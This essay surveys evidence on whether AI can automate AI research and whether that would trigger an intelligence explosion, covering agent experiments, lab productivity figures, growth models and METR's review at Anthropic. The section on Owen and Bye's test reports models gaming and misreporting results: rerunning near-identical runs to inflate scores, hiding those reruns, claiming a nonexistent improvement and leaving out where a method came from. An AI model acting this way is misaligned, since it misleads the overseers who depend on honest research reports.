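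Agents are also good at experiments when someone else has set the goal and a computer can measure the results. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that spent about two days trying to shorten the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by about 11%. Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who built the model, said he had not found these changes himself. Such work is useful, and people find it tedious. But in a public contest to train a similar model quickly, entrants have credited AI with help on only four recent improvements, out of 77 records since May 2024 that have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4.

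Newer models may be moving beyond tuning. In another contest, to train an image classifier as fast as possible, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule. Anthropic's later model Fable added its own ideas to the best existing solution, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*.

### Finding a new method

Inventing a method is harder when nobody has said what kind of method to look for. The best result so far comes from Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97%,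 using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) ran a test that gave models less of this kind of help. They looked for a recent paper that the models could not have seen and chose one that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a way of training a model on its own earlier mistakes. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing baseline, and compared the gains with those in the paper. Each model had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access.

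On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and discarded gains that violated the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve on the baseline, although the model reported an improvement.

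Models that already knew the answer did better but still didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, and did not mention where the method came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Even with the right idea, the models struggled to make it work.

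CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, reached a similar result in July 2026 (*Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). It gave agents two research questions from work not yet published, and the researchers who had done that work reviewed the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. A repeat with a different model and different agent software ran into the same problems.

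Both tests are small, and Epoch's is hard because Owen and Bye chose a human method that had worked. Many human researchers with the same budget would also have failed to match it, though nobody has measured how many. A fairer comparison would give a sample of human teams the same task from scratch. Without that comparison, the result shows that these models could not reliably produce a good paper on demand, but not that they are worse than a typical researcher.

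A general lack of originality doesn't explain the trouble either. In October 2026 OpenAI released new mathematical results from an unreleased model, many with formal proofs. Mathematics has an advantage because a computer can check a formal proof, whereas finding out whether a new training method works requires someone to run costly experiments and interpret them honestly.

### Choosing problems and judging results

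The agents in Epoch's test did not interpret their results honestly. When Sol and Fable 5 stopped making progress, both reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, so random variation made useless methods look good. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully, which uses up much of the time the agents were meant to save.

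Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly. In records of real research sessions, it found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to each of these points and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

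The human had chosen badly at these moments, so was relatively easy to beat. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the human's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common in real research, a model with those two scores would win about 42% of the time. No one knows how common each kind is, so the test is better evidence that Claude's judgement is improving than that it has overtaken the researchers'.

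People still make most of the decisions about what to research. OpenAI says in its September report that its staff set research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning is a minimal fraction of what its agents write. By November this had begun to change slightly. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' poor judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

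### What the companies count

Both companies publish striking figures for how much research AI does, and it is easy to read more into them than they contain.

Lines of code are the easiest measure to collect and probably the least informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

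Staff give higher estimates. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and notes that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is also sceptical of the estimate.

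OpenAI asked people what they would give up to keep their agents, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. The median of 101 respondents would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. If a team of six with agents is worth a team of ten without them, and output rises in line with headcount, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The two companies asked different questions about different tools, so the answers needn't match, but the gap between 1.7 and 4 is large.

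Anthropic introduced a broader measure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic listed the tasks that make up AI research, weighted them by the human working time they take, and estimated who does them. Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from about 1% or less in February or March. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. People and AI worked together on more than 90% of the research. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude did none of it fully autonomously. Claude itself provided some of the ratings behind the measure.

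OpenAI instead estimates how often its agents finish a task without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and as The Rundown AI points out, researchers may simply have become better at choosing. If researchers never ask agents to pick the next research direction, the rates won't include any failures at it.

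| Measure | Latest figure in 2026 | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude wrote, from Anthropic | More than 80%, May | Lines merged into the codebase | Who decided what to build, and how much the code was worth |
| Research that Claude led, from Anthropic | 26%, August | Tasks done mostly by Claude, weighted by human working time | How much depended on the person supervising |
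| Success without help, from OpenAI | 46% for tasks of two to four hours, October | Tasks that researchers delegated | Tasks that they kept for themselves |
| Agents' running time, from OpenAI | 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, October | Hours that agents spent running | Whether the output was any good |

All four measures could rise a long way even if nobody had automated AI research. Suppose that AI did 95% of the tasks in a research project instantly, and that people did the remaining 5% at their old speed. The project would take a twentieth of the time, but it still couldn't continue without people. The measures are therefore better evidence of how fast research goes than of whether AI can do it alone. METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated that Anthropic's recent progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate, and thought AI assistance was probably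 the main reason.

OpenAI says it has already built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could still fail to finish most four-hour tasks alone, because an intern can ask for help. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

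Anthropic doubts that the missing judgement matters as much as it seems to. It argues that great ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at that. But the method in Epoch's test was the sort of solid, useful advance that researchers publish between breakthroughs, and the models could not match it even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. So the models of mid-2026, at least, could not yet make some of this ordinary progress on their own.

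Anthropic's fallback position is more persuasive. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, researchers can each direct far more work than before by spending nearly all their time choosing problems and leaving the rest to Claude. AI research could then speed up a great deal while still needing a few people to steer it.

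## Whether automated AI research speeds itself up

AI could make research ten times faster without the pace continuing to increase. In 1965, however, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Bostrom's route to superintelligence depends on something like this explosion, and so does the argument that a state could turn a small lead in AI into an insurmountable one.

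Good's argument is missing a step, because ideas tend to get harder to find. Progress can keep accelerating only if AI adds research labour faster than the remaining improvements get harder.

### The feedback loop

A company with fully automated research could improve its AI without buying more chips. Suppose its AI researchers find a way to run on half the computing power. The company can then run twice as many of them on the same chips, they find the next improvement sooner, and the cycle repeats. Two things hold the cycle back. Improvements get harder to find once the easiest have been made, and researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

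Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden put these forces into equations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model is "semi-endogenous", an economists' term for models in which progress comes from research but slows down unless the research effort keeps growing. It has three parts:

Growth of S per month = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

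L = d × S

- S is the level of AI software, which includes algorithms, training data and everything else apart from chips. It doubles when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI.
- R is the total research input. It combines L, the labour of the AI researchers, with C, the computing power for experiments, which stays fixed.
- α is the weight of labour in research, as against experiments.
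- λ measures how well research works in parallel. If it is below 1, doubling the research input less than doubles the output.
- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.
- a, b, c and d are constants that set the starting speed.

The third equation adds feedback, since better software means more research labour. Because C is fixed, R is proportional to S^α. Substituting that into the first equation makes the growth of S proportional to S^(λα + 1 − β). Dividing by S gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to S^(λα − β). As software improves, this rate rises if λα is larger than β and falls if λα is smaller.

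The ratio λα/β is r, the returns to research. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Because r is also the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research labour doubles, researchers can try to estimate it from the history of human research.

### Why the first jump can matter more than r

In the same equations, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p is λα. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every 3 months. Its middle estimates are that full automation would at first make software progress eight times as fast and that p is 0.3. The first doubling would then take 0.375 months, or about 11 days. Each later doubling would take about 3% less time than the last if r is 1.2, and about 9% more if r is 0.7.

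| Doublings of software | At the recent pace | With the eightfold jump, r = 0.7 | With the eightfold jump, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (about a thousandfold) | 30 months | 5.8 months | 3.2 months |
| 20 (about a millionfold) | 60 months | 20 months | 5.5 months |
| 30 (about a billionfold) | 90 months | 54 months | 7.1 months |

Over the first ten doublings, the jump matters more than whether r exceeds 1. Without the jump, ten doublings would take about 26 months even at r = 1.2. By 30 doublings, r matters a great deal, because at r = 0.7 progress falls back to its old pace after about 23 doublings. Evidence that r is below 1 would therefore show that the speed-up eventually fades, but it would not rule out ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, before then.

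The jump also increases the software advantage that a given lead provides. Suppose a rival automates its research three months after the leader, and nothing leaks in the meantime. At the recent pace, the leader would be one doubling of software ahead. After an eightfold jump, it would be about six doublings ahead if r is 0.7 and about nine if r is 1.2, so its software would be roughly 76 or 580 times as good as the rival's by this measure.

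### Where the estimates of r come from

The best data come from chess. Whenever the developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, adopt a change, they estimate how much it improves the program's rating. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts those gains into the extra computing power that would have had the same effect, and measures research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. It estimates r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is just below the threshold, but close enough that the true value could be above it.

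Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. All four median estimates were above 1, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1, and each relied on only an average rate of progress, in effect a single data point. Estimates of r for the US economy as a whole are only about 0.3. Research on software does seem to have unusually high returns, but Epoch AI did not think the data were strong evidence that software alone could drive an explosion.

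In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson were more confident. They compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown, and concluded that software had probably improved faster, which would mean r is above 1.

For the later simulation, Forethought started from an estimate for computer vision and adjusted it step by step:

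| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run count too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger computers, for which nobody has yet designed algorithms | 1.7 |
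| Returns get worse in the years before full automation | 1.2 |

The last figure is the median, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and it depends heavily on judgement. In the second row, for example, Forethought doubled r as a compromise between estimates of 1.7 times from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 times from studies of human productivity. If the other steps stay the same, multiplying by 1.7 gives a final r of about 1.0, and multiplying by 2.5 gives about 1.5. This one uncertain step can therefore determine whether progress accelerates in the median case.

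The underlying data have faults that no adjustment can fully repair. Researchers often measure research effort by counting the papers in a field, but ideas cross between fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which owe a great deal to computer vision work that a count of language papers misses. Counting only the staff and computers of AI companies misses academic research. If academic effort has grown more slowly than company effort, then so has total effort, and an estimate of r based on company figures is too low.

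Measures of progress are also poor. For most kinds of software, analysts have only an average rate over several years, so they assume that progress was steady. But it may have accelerated with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering.

The equation itself also has problems. Economists designed it for whole economies, in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but here it has to describe research labour that grows a thousandfold in months. It sets no firm limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time to run. It also treats greater intelligence as equivalent to some number of extra copies. Nobody knows how many copies would match a given gain in intelligence, and even unlimited copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019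 language model, would not have achieved much.

### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times, drawing its inputs at random from ranges they considered plausible. One input, the initial jump in speed, ranged from 2 to 32 times. They imagined an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times the labour. Five AI researchers surveyed about this case estimated, on average, a fivefold speed-up in overall AI progress, or about tenfold in software. Other methods gave higher figures. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of eight, partly because weaker AI will already have found many of the easy improvements by then.

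They also assumed that software has a ceiling, 6 to 16 years of progress away at recent rates, and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. In their median case, r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance, so the acceleration is temporary.

They estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. A "year" here means the progress normally made from better software and extra chips together, and software alone would have to supply all of it. In a version where AI speeds research up gradually before fully automating it, the chance of ten years in one rose to about 32%.

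The authors call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. Their separate estimate of a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump follows almost directly from the range they chose for r. On a logarithmic scale, about 58% of the range from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1. If they had centred a range of the same width on 1, the figure would have been 50%. I think the simulation gives good reason to consider several years of progress in one year a real possibility, but it is weak evidence about how likely that is.

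### Chips and money

The simulation is conservative in one respect because it leaves out any growth in computing power. AI could also design better chips and help build more of them, though both would have to wait for factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain an acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

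Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine several kinds of research with a second feedback loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, the point at which output in the model becomes infinite, within six years. Trammell and Korinek, however, find in a review of the economics of full automation that automating production would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone.

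### Acceleration without infinity

Nobody expects anything real to become infinite, so the prediction of infinity may reveal a mistake in the equations that produce it. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that these equations leave out the *generation time*, the time it takes to go around the loop once.

Somebody has to design, train and test a better AI before it can work on the next one, but the usual equations assume that every tiny improvement starts helping with research immediately. If a cycle can never take less than a week, at most 52 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the year's total is finite however large the gains are. Progress could become infinite in a finite time only if the cycles shrank towards zero length. In an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers double in speed after two years, the AIs running on them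 need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycles could become that short. He finds it plausible that growth would instead accelerate while automation shortens the cycle, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate once the cycle can't get any shorter, and eventually level off. This would be much less dramatic than a singularity but not obviously much safer. He points out that if AI made research just ten times faster and the acceleration stopped there, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

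His analysis also limits what an estimate of r can show, because whether growth runs away depends on returns along the whole path, and a measurement covers only a short stretch of it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the dynamics of self-improvement "poorly understood" and suggests looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws" that would predict the later course from early data. Such laws would have the same limitation, because they would have to assume that the early pattern continues, which is the point in dispute.

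Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology to improvements in AI. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. For AI, Burtsev defines the number as the extra research productivity that an improvement feeds back into later work, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain leads to larger ones in later cycles if this number is above 1, and its effects fade if the number is below 1.

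In his basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing this number. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that AI research has become self-amplifying, and the self-amplifying phase could begin before anyone notices an acceleration. Feedback can also matter below the threshold of 1. In one of his scenarios the number never reaches 1, but feedback brings superintelligence forward from year 96 to year 74. He chose the inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts.

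Burtsev also shows that several laboratories could cross the threshold together even when none could alone. An idea from one laboratory improves another's tools, and some of the benefit eventually returns to the first. This affects whether acceleration leads to power. If the acceleration depends on laboratories learning from each other, a company or state that seals itself off to get ahead will lose some of that acceleration.

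### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad (2024) makes the best-developed sceptical case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will go through a sustained period of accelerating growth until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

He first argues that this is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often stops. A 1960 model fitted to the accelerating growth of the world's population predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. His second reason is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 new drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

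Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If a tenth of the work couldn't be sped up, the whole could go at most ten times faster. The fourth is physical limits, such as the heat that chips produce and the size of atoms. Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. For example, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess ratings, and similar results in Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

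Thorstad then argues that the best-known defences of the hypothesis don't overcome these doubts. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He cites the difference between Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person. Thorstad replies that one example from the earliest days of computing, when there was plenty of easy progress to make, can't show that returns won't diminish later.

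In Bostrom's version, the rate at which AI improves equals the design effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. He gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For instance, once engineers can simulate a human brain on a computer, they might quickly find ways to make the simulation run faster. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might come quickly, but finds no reason in Bostrom to think they would continue to superintelligence.

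The objection about ideas is less damaging than it looks, because the models already include it through β. Research on chips became far less productive, yet chips improved exponentially for decades because companies kept adding researchers and money. With automated research, the improvements themselves supply the extra labour, and a decline in research productivity doesn't show whether they supply enough. The estimate of 0.3 for the whole economy supports Thorstad, but the higher estimates for software count against him.

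The objection from chess ratings depends on the choice of scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, as Ord explains, so progress that looks linear in Elo points looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence, so the data don't show that intelligence has grown slowly.

The point about bottlenecks is sound, but a tenfold limit still allows a decade of progress in one year, which is the pace that worries Ord. Thorstad says that diminishing returns may not be a serious threat to research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His case is strong against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but much weaker against Forethought's median case, which already includes diminishing returns and a ceiling. It also wouldn't refute arguments like Carlsmith's, which don't need an intelligence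 explosion.

### Whether it has already begun

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to check whether AI research is accelerating itself now. They ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. For that to happen, the product of three quantities must be greater than 1:

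- the return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
- the increase in research effort that comes from more capable AI;
- the increase in AI capability that comes from more efficient algorithms.

They put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. For the third, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The acceleration continues only if those 0.065 points produce at least 1% more research, which means a full point has to produce about 15% more.

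They then compared this threshold with what Anthropic's staff had reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. If researchers have since become four times as productive, as the survey at Anthropic suggested, each point has come with a productivity gain of about 9%. Meeting the threshold over the whole period would have required a roughly tenfold gain. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point.

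Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger. The growing feedback matters because an average since early 2025 includes months when AI was of little use to researchers, so the most recent points may be worth much more than 9%.

The first half is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If it grows tenfold and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would already be above it. But research inputs may have grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The companies have the figures that would reduce this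 uncertainty but have published few of them.

Even a real acceleration might be brief. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that cost the same, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. If they made that process free, training would still cost half as much as before, and progress would then stall.

An acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help AI improve algorithms, which are all the loop requires, from the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, but slowly at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, though it could spread to other abilities, for instance if AI researchers discovered how to make models learn new skills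 from very little data.

That distinction matters as much for conflict as for the economy. A narrow acceleration would probably make AI better at finding flaws in an opponent's software, because a computer can check whether an attack works. It would be less likely to make AI better at judging how a general will react to a bluff, which is much harder to check. Anyone who argues that faster AI research would lead to an AI that could defeat organised opposition has to explain how the gains would extend to such judgements, or why skills like finding software flaws would be enough.

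## What could stop the acceleration, and how much has been measured

In the equations behind Forethought's simulation, more research labour always speeds up progress, even if the company never buys another chip. This might not be true in real laboratories. AI systems doing research need chips to test their ideas and data to train on, and they may still need people for some of the work. If any of these runs short, adding more AI systems will eventually achieve very little.

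### How a shortage of chips caps progress

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula to AI research:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the effective research effort, K is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight of computing power. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. This leaves only the term for computing power, so F can never exceed γ^(1/ρ) × K.

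Suppose K and L both start at 1 and have equal weights. With an elasticity of 0.714, ρ is −0.4 and the cap is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. Forethought gave roughly this example in a 2025 post on computing bottlenecks, where an elasticity of about 0.7 meant that even unlimited research labour would make software progress at most about six times as fast. The table shows the speed-up from extra labour on the same chips, ignoring duplicated work. The column for 900 times the labour matches Forethought's imagined company with fully automated research.

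| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.714 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 16 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | No cap |

Forethought's simulation uses an elasticity of 1. If the true figure is 0.9, there is a cap, but it is too high to matter much. If it is 0.7, the cap would end an explosion early. The two cases look much alike with only ten times the labour, so it will be hard to tell from the early stages of automation which is right.

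### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of the spending fell. Companies do this when they can easily use computing power in place of people, and their estimate of σ is 2.58, far above 1.

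But the companies were also training much larger models, and researchers may learn what they need only from experiments close to the size of the newest model. If so, the relevant input is the number of such experiments, and the price of each one rose faster than wages. The companies were then spending a growing share of their money on experiments even as these became more expensive relative to labour, which suggests that labour could not replace them. In this version of the economic model, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

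Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, even though it is one of the inputs they are trying to study. They acknowledge that the low estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The high estimate comes from the simpler model. If that model were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

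The underlying dispute is about how well small experiments predict what will work at full scale. AI systems doing research might become better than people at designing experiments, discarding bad ideas before testing them and learning from small tests. If they did, spending patterns from 2014 to 2024 would be a poor guide to the cap. If they did not, and σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu find that software alone could drive an explosion only if ideas became *easier* to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

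*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 review by Chan, Winter and colleagues, calls the evidence on computing power mixed for much the same reason. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The review points out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but that such experiments may reveal little about models much larger than today's.

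### Data and training time

Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for an AI that is better than they are. Developers have recently avoided both problems in mathematics and programming by having models make their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. Much of AI research suits this method, since an agent can change a training program and measure the result. Biology suits it less, because the feedback is slow and expensive. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to limit an acceleration to some fields than to prevent it.

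Training also takes time. The longest runs last three months or more, and adding researchers does not by itself shorten them. Ord thinks the usual equations leave out this minimum cycle time. Companies could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving one model after its main training run, or by finding faster ways to train a model of the same ability. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much either method could help.

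### Tasks that only people can do

Thorstad's limit is an example of Amdahl's law. A project in which people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed can become at most ten times faster. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply a similar idea to the whole economy. They call the slow tasks "weak links" because growth in everything else cannot fully make up for them.

How much a weak link matters depends on whether more of one task can compensate for less of another. A laboratory short of people who can choose good experiments might, for example, run many more mediocre ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, includes this possibility in a model of AI research. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and AI labour is unlimited, then the most research that L human researchers and their AIs can produce is:

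L × (1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity between research tasks, not between labour and chips. When σ is close to zero, the formula becomes L/(1 − α), which is Amdahl's law. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, automating 90% of tasks raises the cap to about 370 times the human output, instead of ten times. Amdahl's law therefore gives the lowest cap, and anyone who relies on it has to show that more work on the automated tasks can't substitute for the remaining human ones.

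A high cap matters only if there is enough AI labour to approach it. Tadepalli separates *capability*, the share of research tasks AI can do, from *efficiency*, the amount of work AI does on each chip. Suppose the chips can supply ten times as much labour as the human researchers. With 90% of tasks automated, total research effort is about 11 times what the researchers could manage alone. Automating 99% adds almost nothing, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. If the chips could supply a thousand times the human labour, moving from 90% to 99% would raise total effort from about 210 to about 960 times what the researchers could manage alone.

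In this model, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research. Tadepalli estimates a return for each, and a return above 1 means that it improves fast enough. For capability, he uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled every four to seven months. From this he estimates a return on capability of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

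An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of about ten. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so if Whitfill and Wu's low elasticity is right, the chance of an explosion is well below 49%.

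Chan and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that automation could advance fast enough that the tasks left to humans would not stop the acceleration. They rely on the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can produce an explosion even if humans still do some tasks. They call this evidence indirect, since nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow the rest. In September they judged that the productivity gains from AI were still below the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

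### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came two months later, is the most detailed outside evidence on what is happening inside a company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

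*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR had sole control over its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published version, and it redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible commercial reason, but outsiders still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

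The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

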